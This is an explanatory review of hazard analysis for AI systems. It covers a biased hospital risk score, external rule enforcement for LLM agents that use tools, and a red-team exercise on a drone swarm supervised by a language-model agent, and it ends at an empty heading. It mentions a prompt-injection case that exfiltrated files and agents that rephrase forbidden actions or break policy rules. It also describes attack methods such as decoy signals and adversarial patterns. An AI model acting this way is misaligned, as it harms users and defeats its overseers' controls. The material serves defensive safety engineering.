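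The two methods produced many of the same findings. With both, the researchers found filters that removed too much or too little. They also found that a filter meant to exclude foreign-language captions could remove new English words that are common only in certain social groups, so the generator might not recognize the vocabulary of artists from those groups. The researchers knew of no earlier discussion of this hazard, but they could find it with a simple list of processing steps.

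With STPA, they also found faults in coordination between teams. In one unsafe control action, the responsible ML team sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late. This can lead to all three hazards they had listed for the training data: pictures that match their captions poorly, harmful content and a lack of diversity. The FMEA table lists a missing filtering requirement as a cause of failure, but the method does not require the analyst to ask who should have issued the requirement, or when.

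They found a missing feedback channel the same way. The product team adjusts the model but does not see the results from the other team's filters. If the output filter rejects half the pictures of a certain kind, the product team doesn't know and may set the wrong limits on the model. In the FMEA of the input filter, the safeguard against such errors is that the product team monitors user complaints. Complaints are feedback too, but they come only from people who noticed a problem and reported it.

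These additions are few, and the comparison may understate what FMEA can find. The researchers all had less than ten years' experience in safety engineering, and a more practised FMEA analyst might have included the teams' handovers as steps in the process. According to the paper, such faults rarely appear in the research literature because companies treat their internal delays as confidential. That confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the faults are real.

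### A review of 100 incidents

Incidents that have already happened are easier to check. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near harm from AI. Schulker is the analyst who listed the 17 unsafe control actions for the planning assistant.

Walsh and Schulker selected incidents using labels devised by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports that the centre had classified more than 200 incidents with its framework. Walsh and Schulker kept those in which AI played a meaningful part and someone or something suffered injury, loss or damage, or narrowly escaped it.

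In 100 such incidents they found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Death or injury and property damage were the most common losses. These losses came mostly from AI systems that move, typically because the system did not keep a minimum distance from something else, though some came from systems that advise on medical care. People also lost their freedom, income or benefits. In those cases an AI system had usually supported a social, judicial or workplace decision, and the hazard was a sanction imposed or a benefit withheld.

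Walsh and Schulker observe that none of these losses or hazards is unique to AI. A vehicle that drives too close to a pedestrian is in the same hazardous state whether a person or a program is steering. They expect AI systems to differ in their unsafe control actions and the causes of those actions. If they are right, analysts of an AI product can start from their industry's existing hazard lists.

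The review cannot show how common each loss is, because the database contains only reported incidents and the selection left out less tangible harms. It also does not count the incidents that involved missing feedback or describe the tests that developers had run beforehand. It establishes that AI systems in use have caused a recurring set of losses, but not that evaluations missed them. Examining that second claim requires the details of a single case. Walsh and Schulker analysed incident 124, the hospital risk score.

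### A risk score that predicted costs

Many health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide who gets a place. The algorithm in this case used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the total cost of their care the next year. It did not use the patient's race. Hospitals treated the predicted cost as a proxy for medical need, which is harder to measure.

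The system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If their scores were above the 55th, it referred them to their doctors, who saw some background information and considered whether to enrol them.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with patients' health, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The study measured health by each patient's number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

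The researchers simulated a fairer selection to find out how this affected places in the programme. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias came from using cost as a proxy for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues cite several likely reasons, including practical obstacles for poorer patients, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The algorithm predicted these lower costs correctly, but the hospitals interpreted them as lower need.

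The researchers state their test for bias as an equation:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

R is the risk score, Y is an outcome and E is its average. A score is unbiased in this sense if Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. With cost as Y, the equation nearly held. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The equation failed at the same scores when Y was the number of chronic conditions, so whether the algorithm passed as unbiased depended on which outcome the tester chose.

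### What doctors, administrators and engineers lacked

CAST analysts collect the facts about a loss, draw the control structure, examine each controller's part in the loss, look for flaws in the structure as a whole and recommend changes. In the hospital case, engineers train the algorithm and administrators approve it for use. The algorithm enrols patients or refers them to doctors, who make their own decisions. Walsh and Schulker traced how people in each role contributed to the loss.

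| Controller | Part in the loss | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect proxy for need | How the model produced its scores; how well it worked in use |
| Engineers | Chose past claims and future cost as the measure of need | The medical and social setting; how well the model worked in use |
| Doctors | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | How the model produced its scores; how its decisions differed between groups |

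Doctors see patients one at a time, so they can't tell that one group averages 4.8 conditions and another 3.8 unless someone adds up the results for each group. The administrators could have ordered this but had no regular measure of which patients were being enrolled. The engineers, who could have changed the model, heard nothing about its results in the hospitals. Walsh and Schulker propose tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients, which would have made the pattern visible to doctors, administrators and engineers.

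One reason they give for the engineers' choice is that no better measure of need was available, which fits poorly with the 2019 study. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients and counted the chronic conditions of each group, so it evidently had the data for a better measure.

The analysis also describes the algorithm as enrolling patients above the 97th percentile on its own, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues describe it as identifying them. Hospital staff enrolled only 1.3% of the sample, although about 3% should have scored above that threshold. Doctors and eligibility rules must therefore have had more influence than the diagram shows.

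The doctors did little with that influence to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the researchers' test suggests that a gap this small could easily be chance. If it had instead picked those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

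Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations:

- Developers should involve medical specialists and people from diverse backgrounds in the design and review of the algorithm.
- They should train it to predict something other than cost, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
- Hospitals should collect and publish anonymised results of its decisions, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see differences between groups.
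- Hospitals should consider other divisions of work between the model and the doctor. The model could advise the doctor, for example, or audit the doctor's decisions.

There is strong evidence for changing what the model predicts. At the same risk scores, the Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The case for a different division of work is weaker. Walsh and Schulker themselves warn that it would help only if doctors did not share the algorithm's bias, and the enrolment figures give little reason for confidence. Nobody has measured the effect of the other two recommendations, though publishing the results would provide the missing feedback.

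Walsh and Schulker drew their diagram in hindsight, after the 2019 study had established the loss, the biased proxy and a good replacement for it. Their analysis adds an explanation of why the people who ran the system had not noticed the problem.

### Whether a better evaluation would have exposed the proxy

A more accurate test of the kind already in use would not have revealed the problem. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. An algorithm that predicted every patient's cost perfectly would get a perfect score in such an evaluation and still rank Black patients too low. Testing it on more patients would only make the evaluators more confident in the result. Even a check for racial bias would have found almost none if it had compared costs.

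Testing the score against patients' health would have exposed the problem, and that test would still have been a model evaluation. Obermeyer and colleagues compared a model's output with medical records and used no hazard analysis. They also trained three new models on different targets and tested them on the third of the data held out from training. For each model, they examined the patients it ranked in the top 3% for risk.

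| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients as a share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last, but an evaluator who looked only at the shares of costs and conditions would see three models of roughly similar quality, each somewhat better at its own task. The increase could be found without any hospital using the models. The manufacturer could repeat the main analysis on its own data, so in principle it could have done so before selling the algorithm.

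Model evaluations could therefore have found this hazard, but they missed it because the evaluators measured the model against the same proxy that its developers had trained it on. The same can happen with a language model if, for instance, its developer trains it to produce answers that a grading program scores highly and then uses a similar program to evaluate it.

Supporters of system-level analysis can reply that their method leads people to choose the right test. An analyst who starts from the hazard that patients with great needs do not get into the programme has an obvious reason to ask whether cost measures need, unlike one who starts from the model's target. This is plausible, but no one has tried it without already knowing the answer. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, because the programme was partly meant to save money, and people throughout the industry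 had made the same choice. An STPA analyst who interviewed those people might well have accepted it too.

No test of the score could have revealed everything that went wrong. Doctors were supposed to catch patients whom the algorithm ranked too low, but nobody could measure how doctors would respond to it before it was in use. Only feedback from the hospitals could show whether they caught these patients, and the developer would have had to interpret it carefully, because feedback can also mislead. For example, a rising number of Black patients in the programme would look like progress even if those left out were still sicker than the White patients who got in.

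## An agent that passes data between tools

An agent that sends emails or changes records can do irreversible harm, so its developers need controls that work before it acts. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to design such controls. They look for hazards in how an agent uses its tools, then turn these into rules that a program outside the model could enforce.

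An agent works in a loop. The model chooses a tool and writes its input, the tool runs, and the result goes into the model's context, the text the model uses to choose the next step. The result of one tool call can therefore affect every later call.

### A calendar agent and a leaked appointment

The example agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools: `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message to any address. This job would be hard for a fixed program because a clash often has several solutions and people may need to negotiate by email.

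In the example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day. The agent points out a work meeting with Bob at the same hour and offers to move it to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies Bob, but its email also discloses details of the appointment. As a sequence of tool calls, the loss scenario looks like this:

| Tool call | Why it seems acceptable | What happens to the private data |
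|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | The agent must read the calendar to find clashes | The appointment enters the model's context |
| `update_event` | The user has agreed to the new time | It stays in the context |
| `send_email` | Bob needs to know that the meeting has moved | The model includes it in the message to Bob |

If each call were checked separately, and only for whether the agent may use that tool, all three calls would pass. The harm comes from information that the model carries from one tool to another, and it can occur without an attacker.

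Untrusted data can also cause harm in this way. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and post their contents publicly.

An evaluator could catch the calendar leak by giving the complete agent a calendar that includes a sensitive appointment. A test of how well the model writes emails would miss the leak if the prompt mentioned only Bob's meeting, because the model would have nothing sensitive to disclose. Doshi and colleagues did not run the example on a language model, so it shows that the leak is possible but not how often a current model would cause it.

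### From losses to requirements

The analysts' version of STPA starts with the people affected, including those who never use the product. For each group, they list what its members value and define a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. The analysts then ask what the agent could do to cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements.

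The calendar agent must meet two requirements. Its notifications may contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. It must also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

The paper does not draw a control structure or go through the four kinds of unsafe control action, although both of its requirements fit that scheme. The agent takes a control action it should not when it emails private details to Bob, and fails to take a needed one when it moves the meeting without telling him. A diagram would also have shown that the user lacks feedback, since the user approves the new time but never sees the text of the email.

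### From a hazard to a controller

A requirement has no effect until something enforces it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) work through how to enforce requirements for a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. A user might ask for dog-friendly trails in a certain district, and the chatbot fetches data from a trail website and writes an answer. As far as the researchers knew, its only controls were its written instructions and ChatGPT's built-in safeguards.

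With a language model's help, the researchers identified 20 groups of people with an interest in the product, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the system has no central place for monitoring its performance and users' feedback, so, as in the hospital case, the people able to fix a problem might never hear of it. Their solution was a dashboard that collects data from the model and the website, with automatic alerts when something looks wrong.

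They then applied the last two steps of STPA to this new controller and found its design naive, because nothing ensured that an operator would check the dashboard regularly or keep checking after a run of false alarms. They therefore added a procedure for finding and eliminating false alerts, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

The example makes designing a controller look easier than it usually is, because describing the hazard as the lack of a dashboard already implies the remedy. The researchers also didn't build the system. But their second round of analysis is important for the calendar agent, because a request for the user's confirmation is also a controller, and users who see too many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

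### Rules on data flow and tool order

Doshi and colleagues want a program to intercept each of the calendar agent's tool calls and check it before it runs. Since such a program cannot reliably judge whether a sentence reveals something personal, they restate the two requirements in terms that it can check:

- All details of an event are private to its attendees, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient, though users can confirm how private an item is.
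- Each `update_event` call must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

The data-flow rule checks where information came from rather than what it means. Bob isn't attending the appointment, so nothing from that event may reach him, whether it is embarrassing or not. The rule on tool order could not prevent the leak, because emailing Bob is the right action at the right time. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses actions that happen out of order or too often, and explicitly does not cover a secret inside a permitted call. The rule on tool order is still necessary, because an agent that never emailed anyone would comply with the data-flow rule.

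The proposal has four kinds of enforcement, so that the user does not have to approve every call.

| Kind of rule | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Stops a call automatically | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a call | Every attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allowlist | Lets a call proceed without asking | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
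| Confirmation | Asks the user | An email that may need to include private information |

To apply these rules, the program needs labels that describe each piece of data and what each tool can do. Agents can connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, but MCP has only a few optional annotations for this. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to declare at least its capabilities (such as reading, writing or running code), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. The program could then block private data from any tool that writes to the outside world. If data were labeled "unsure" for personal information, the program would ask the user.

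A wrong label can let private data through. If the calendar tool marked every event title as public, the agent could send the appointment's title to Bob without breaking the rule. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but for other tools it would need trusted vendors or some form of certification.

### What a rule can guarantee

A test can estimate how often an agent leaks data, but a clean result does not rule out a leak. If the agent leaks in a proportion *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent test runs is

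(1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent leaks data in one of every 1,000 runs on average, the chance that it completes 1,000 test runs without a leak is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A company whose staff made 50,000 calendar changes a year could expect around 50 leaks from an agent that had passed its test. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the test resembles real use.

A rule outside the model can block the leak no matter what the model writes, even in situations no tester thought of. This guarantee holds only if every call passes through the check, the labels are correct, and the rule describes the hazard properly. Sampling the model's behaviour can't give this kind of guarantee, however large the sample.

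Doshi and colleagues checked the logic of their rules with Alloy, a language for describing systems formally, and its program for finding violations. They described the tools, messages, labels and execution steps, and the program examined every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

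Only this formal model has been implemented. It shows that the rules are sufficient in a simplified description of the agent, where the labels are assumed to be correct. The program to intercept real tool calls, the extension to MCP and trials in real workflows are still planned.

### Safe systems with unreliable agents

These rules are useful only if a system can be safe while its model is not. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) argue that it can, because critical systems have always relied on people who make mistakes. Safety engineers distinguish two responses to human error. The "person approach" blames the individual and tries to correct them with training or discipline. The "system approach" also changes the person's surroundings, so that errors become less likely or do less damage. Retraining a model corresponds to the person approach, and Bellay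 and colleagues think the system around an agent deserves more attention.

One analysis takes a well-known list of twelve causes of human error and finds a counterpart in AI agents for each. Fatigue, for instance, corresponds to having more context than the model can process. Some of these weaknesses are particularly relevant to tool use. An agent may take several harmless steps without recognising that together they amount to something forbidden. It may also reject a forbidden action at first, then rephrase it to itself until it seems acceptable. A rule that checks the tool call itself does not depend on how the agent has described the action.

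The proposed measures include narrow tool interfaces that make the agent's output easier to check, restricted languages for its inputs and outputs, and a second agent that reviews the first one's plans. The reviewer would also be a fallible model, so it might make errors rarer but could not rule them out.

This is a position paper without measurements, and the comparison with people has limits. Bellay and colleagues write that agents are often less stable than humans, and that small changes in wording sometimes cause large changes in their behaviour. That instability makes outside controls more necessary, but it also means controls designed for human mistakes may not be enough.

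### When the rules block useful work

The main objection to such controls is that rules strict enough to prevent the hazard may also stop the agent from doing its job. The calendar example has this problem. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, represent a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people allowed to read the data and t is its level of trust. When two pieces of data come together, the label of the combination is

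(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece.

The user and Bob may both read about their meeting, but only the user may read about the appointment. Once `list_events` has put both events into the model's context, a strict checker treats everything the model writes as private to the user, because it cannot trace the words back to one event or the other. It would block even a harmless message saying that the meeting is now at 3 pm. Since the other rule requires an email to Bob, the agent has no permitted way to finish the task. Each safety rule is reasonable alone, but together they create an interaction hazard.

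Doshi and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness for stronger guarantees. Their most conservative option, which forbids any email after `list_events`, would make the calendar agent almost useless because it has no other way to find clashes. They also suggest milder options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or allowing emails that follow an approved template.

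Labels of this kind can only become stricter as a task continues, a problem known as label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents that share tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls. They measured the proportion of calls that involved a sensitive label, since a checker might block those. In one experiment, 4 of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data. Routing messages through a central agent raised the proportion of calls involving a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal layout.

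Labels spread less far when agents communicated directly and when the work was divided among more agents. But if every agent is connected to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links to monitor, which is 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No design eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers also need safe ways to remove labels. They did not run a language model, and a real checker might not block every call that has a sensitive label.

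Kravchenko and colleagues measured completed tasks instead. When their system blocks a call, it suggests permitted next steps, such as getting approval for that one call. The agent can also read risky material in a temporary copy of itself, which can return only a few fixed types of value. In 20 simulated office scenarios, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs. The rate fell to 56.5% without the temporary copies and to 35% without the suggested next steps.

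No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so blocking alone was safe but prevented most of the work. The fall is probably larger than in an ordinary office, because the researchers designed the scenarios to stress this kind of recovery. The corresponding author's address is at Archestra, a software vendor, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Tests of the trade-off

Simpler rules seem to have much smaller drawbacks. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the calendar example, tested agents on three benchmarks covering airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant, and medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they had a language model write 50 requirements and derived another 38 with an automated form of STPA.

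Across the three benchmarks, 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%) were judged enforceable by ordinary program code. Most of those 93 needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Code could not enforce requirements about tone, invented facts or common sense.

They then ran the agents with and without the coded rules. In both cases, the agent's written instructions contained the full policy.

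| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without coded rules | Tasks completed without coded rules | Tasks completed with coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the coded rules switched on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the same code that counted violations now blocked them. The agents did not complete fewer tasks as a result. The improvements for the car assistant and medical records were statistically significant, while those for the airline could be due to chance. With the medical benchmark's original, more general tools, the agent completed 64% of tasks, not significantly different from 67%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, because an agent that learns why a call failed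 can try a safer one.

These results partly support Bellay's argument. The GPT-4o agent broke a rule in about half of its airline runs, yet the system around it could prevent every violation of that kind. The system could not enforce requirements that code cannot check.

Of the study's three benchmarks, only the one for the car assistant originally scored violations of its policy. GPT-5's 68% completion rate on the airline tasks therefore did not show that a fifth of its runs broke a rule. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks specifically about the security or safety of agents. They found that 61% stated no requirements for the agent's behaviour, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". An evaluator could have found the airline violations without a hazard analysis, but only by writing down the rules and counting how often the agent broke them.

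The study is less useful for answering the objection about the calendar agent. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements needed rules about data flow or tool order, so the results provide little evidence of how much such rules interfere with an agent's useful work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) directly tests a data-flow rule that blocks `send_email` once both untrusted and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. The agent still completed a harmless task, emailing a summary of a report to a colleague, in all five trials, but five trials of one task are weak evidence.

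Developers of general-purpose agents can't write every rule in advance. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write rules for each task, based on the user's request and the tools' documentation. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the rules can require it to read the transaction history and then pay only a sender and an amount listed there. With each of four models, agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of 97 short tasks with the rules than without them. On longer tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with the rules and 45 without.

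Although the average losses were small and rules rarely blocked a call on the short tasks, 11 of the 20 short tasks with a blocked call ended in failure. The blocked call was usually the most important one, such as the change to a payment, and the agent had no other way to make it. One rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had only "London Luxury". Agents recovered better on the longer tasks, where they resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry.

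*Environment Steering* (2026) also uses a language model to write data-flow rules. It reports better safety and task performance overall, though the rules can be too strict or too loose. Rules also cannot settle every question about meaning. Tiffany and colleagues note that no exact check can decide whether an email faithfully summarises a document, so they leave some of these judgements to another language model, which can be wrong.

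Sometimes the loss of useful work is deliberate. *Permission Denied* (2026) places coding agents under a strict security policy, derived from NIST guidance, that makes seven of the benchmark's tasks impossible and leaves 82 solvable. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the operator needs those seven tasks, which a benchmark cannot measure.

All these trials used benchmarks or simulations, not agents that a company uses daily. In daily use, confirmations would also take up people's time, and the protection would depend on how carefully people read them. A user who has approved 200 harmless emails may also approve the one that mentions the medical appointment.

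## A drone swarm supervised through a language-model agent

The calendar agent could leak an appointment without an attacker, but an attacker can also deliberately create the conditions for this kind of hazard. Walsh and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute presented an exercise on this problem in March 2026. One team used STPA-Sec to defend a fictional surveillance system, and another used a modified form of the method to plan attacks on it.

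In the scenario, a swarm of drones patrols the perimeter of a military base. One person supervises all of them through a language-model agent. If a drone detects someone it cannot identify, the system should raise an alert.

### Red teams that attack only the model

A red team imitates an attacker to help an organisation find its weaknesses, and a blue team defends against it. Red teams have tested computer networks for decades but began testing AI models only recently. The institute's researchers had criticised how people red-team AI models, which prompted the exercise.

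*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) draws on a systematic review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about cyber red teaming. In all 99 AI papers, the red team exploited an AI component. None reported agreeing the scope with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more of these stages, but none described an attack on an AI component, even though a real attacker would use whichever part of the system was weakest.

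Sinha and colleagues also think that AI red teaming has too little connection to real harm. Much of it concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. They cite criticism that jailbreak researchers pursue small gains in attack success rates and neglect the consequences. An attacker gains little from a jailbreak if a web search would turn up the same content.

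The review covers publications, which may differ from what red teams do in practice. The figure of 99 out of 99 is not surprising, because a paper would hardly count as AI red teaming if it did not attack an AI component. The missing stages are better evidence, though a company's red team might scan the software around its model and never publish the results.

Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers ignore the division between AI and other software, and that a system can be vulnerable because of how its parts interact, even if each part is secure alone. They are replying to specialists who hold that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own red teams and procedures for disclosing flaws.

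### From the operator to the drones

In the blue team's control structure, a human operator tells the agent what the swarm should do. The agent sends mission commands to the flight control system through a tool server, a program that gives the agent access to a set of functions. The flight control system turns these commands into movements and reports each drone's position and status.

A computer vision model recognises objects in the drones' sensor data and reports what it detects. The agent sends the operator alerts and the system's status, so the operator's view of the perimeter depends on both models.

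The two models also allow attacks that older systems did not. Walsh and colleagues list malicious prompts, visual patterns that cause recognition errors, and corrupted training data.

### The two teams' analyses

The blue team followed the usual steps of STPA-Sec. The red team did not know how the system was built, so it could not draw the real control structure. It worked out what any system with this purpose would have to do, using a design process that Walsh and colleagues credit to Poh, and arrived at five responsibilities:

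- decide on a mission plan
- avoid obstacles and other aircraft
- turn the plan into actions
- keep the drone stable and on its route
- recognise and remember anything it should report

All five existed in the blue team's system. The red team used them to derive unsafe control actions and then attacks. It prioritised attacks that would work on many possible designs, while the blue team prioritised defences that would work in many scenarios.

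Both teams identified the same four losses and largely the same hazards, but they listed the losses in a different order. The blue team put death or injury first, then damage to equipment, failure to defend the base and loss of sensitive information. The red team put loss of sensitive information first and failure to defend the base second.

| Blue team's hazards | Red team's hazards |
|---|---|
| Drone too close to other objects in flight | Drone too close to other aircraft |
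| Drone too close to terrain | Drone too close to the ground or objects |
| System reports hostile activity that is not there; system misses hostile activity | Drone cannot collect and report mission data accurately |
| System sends information over an insecure channel; system releases it to someone unauthorised | Drone cannot protect mission data |
| Adversary captures a drone | Malicious actor gets physical access to a drone |
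| (missed) | Drone becomes uncontrollable |

Walsh and colleagues say the overlap exists because hazards do not depend on how a system is built. By the same reasoning, the blue team's omission is more serious, because the team needed no special knowledge to see that a drone could become uncontrollable.

The analysis has no constraint for loss of control of a drone, so nothing in it directly requires that the operator be able to regain control, or that the drone do something safe if the operator cannot. The omission may have mattered less than it seems, because an uncontrollable drone might hit something or fall into an adversary's hands, and the blue team had listed both of those hazards.

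### When investigating leaves a gap in the patrol

Walsh and colleagues describe three attack scenarios in detail. All three involve the same unsafe control action, in which a drone does not issue an alert even though an unidentified person is present. In one, the drone issues no alert because it is somewhere else.

When a drone picks up an ambiguous signal, it automatically leaves its planned route to investigate. This is desirable, because the signal could come from an intruder. While the drone investigates, it is not watching its part of the perimeter, so an adversary can create ambiguous signals to draw it away from the real threat. The blue team had no defence against this, and the exercise counted the attack as a success.

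A simple calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the gap. Suppose a drone normally passes each point on its route every *T* minutes, and each investigation takes it off the route for *d* minutes. If it makes *n* investigations in one circuit, then resumes where it left off, the longest time that a point can go unobserved is

T + n × d

When a circuit takes 10 minutes and each investigation takes 6, one investigation raises the longest gap from 10 minutes to 16, and three raise it to 28.

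This is an interaction hazard, and testing the parts separately would probably not reveal it. The vision model correctly marks the detection as uncertain, the decision to investigate follows the drone's instructions, and flight control takes the drone to the right place. An evaluator who scored how thoroughly the system followed up uncertain detections would even give higher scores to behaviour that lengthened the gap.

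A simulation of the whole patrol could reveal the hazard if the evaluator recorded how long each stretch went unobserved. Wandering animals might also produce the same gap by accident, without an attacker. Walsh and colleagues argue, in discussing STPA-Sec in general, that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so fixing a flaw may prevent both.

The possible remedies have drawbacks. Another drone could cover the empty stretch, but the swarm would need spare drones. The system could limit how long or how often a drone may leave its route, but the drones would then leave some signals uninvestigated, and one of those might come from a real intruder. Retraining the vision model to give fewer uncertain results would shorten the gaps but not eliminate them, and an overconfident model would miss more intruders.

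### Twenty-one proposed attacks

The blue team had done more about the other two scenarios.

| Attack in general terms | Blue team's defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders pass as friendly forces | Visual tags that identify friendly forces | Attack fails |
| Visual patterns hide people from the vision model | Training the model on such patterns and processing its input were under consideration | Undecided without a practical test |
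| Ambiguous signals draw a drone off its route | None | Attack succeeds |

The undecided case shows where a hazard analysis needs a model evaluation. Analysts can see from a diagram that the system depends on the vision model recognising people, but someone has to test the model to find out how often a pattern would fool it. There is reason to expect poor results. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers for over a decade with little progress in making the models robust. They recommend designs that stay secure even if an AI model does not. For the drones, this might mean a second type of sensor that does not depend on recognising a person in an image.

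The red team proposed 21 attacks. It had planned them without knowing the design of the blue team's system, but 20 (95%) were relevant to it. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52%). Three attacks were counted as successful, 7 as partly successful and 11 as unsuccessful, so 10 (48%) at least partly succeeded.

Walsh and colleagues do not report how many of the unanticipated attacks succeeded. But 11 attacks were unanticipated and only 10 attacks in total had any success, so at least one unanticipated attack must have failed. A defence meant for something else may have stopped it, which would support the blue team's preference for broad defences. It may also have been the one attack that was not relevant to the system.

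The slides list 20 attacks, although they give the total as 21. Judging by their titles, only two target the language model. Four try to mislead the system about what it sees, and the other 14 involve navigation, sensors, power, communications, the drones' patrol behaviour or the operator's attention. By contrast, every AI paper in the institute's review included an attack on an AI component. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec leads red teams to look at the whole system and the dependencies between its parts.

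### Overloaded operators on a real course

One of the red team's ideas was to overwhelm the operator with alerts from several drones. Observations from a real drone programme suggest that this can happen without an attacker. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) studied a five-day certification course at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Trainees supervised up to three drones, first in a simulator and then in flight, and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and watched the results, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries.

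The researchers analysed the course with a version of STPA extended to cover coordination problems. Alerts such as "new detection" generally worked, but sometimes overwhelmed the trainees, who then missed other cues or responded late. Trainees were also unsure how the drones prioritised their sensors and whether a drone would persist with a task. That uncertainty could make the gap in the fictional patrol harder to notice, because operators have less reason to question a drone's absence if they don't know whether it will return to its route.

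Stensrud and colleagues observed people using a working system, which the institute's exercise did not have. However, they do not report how many alerts were missed, and their main analysis covers only two sessions on a single day, one of which the instructors interrupted because of high winds. The trainees also controlled the drones through a graphical interface rather than a language-model agent. An agent that summarised the alerts might reduce the trainees' workload, or it might leave out an important alert.

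Late feedback is also a concern in other military uses of STPA-Sec. In the conference talk *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, Harguess (2025) identified delayed feedback in urgent situations and outputs that bypass validation as hazards in an AI decision-support system. He is the chief technology officer of a company that sells AI assurance services.

### What the exercise can support

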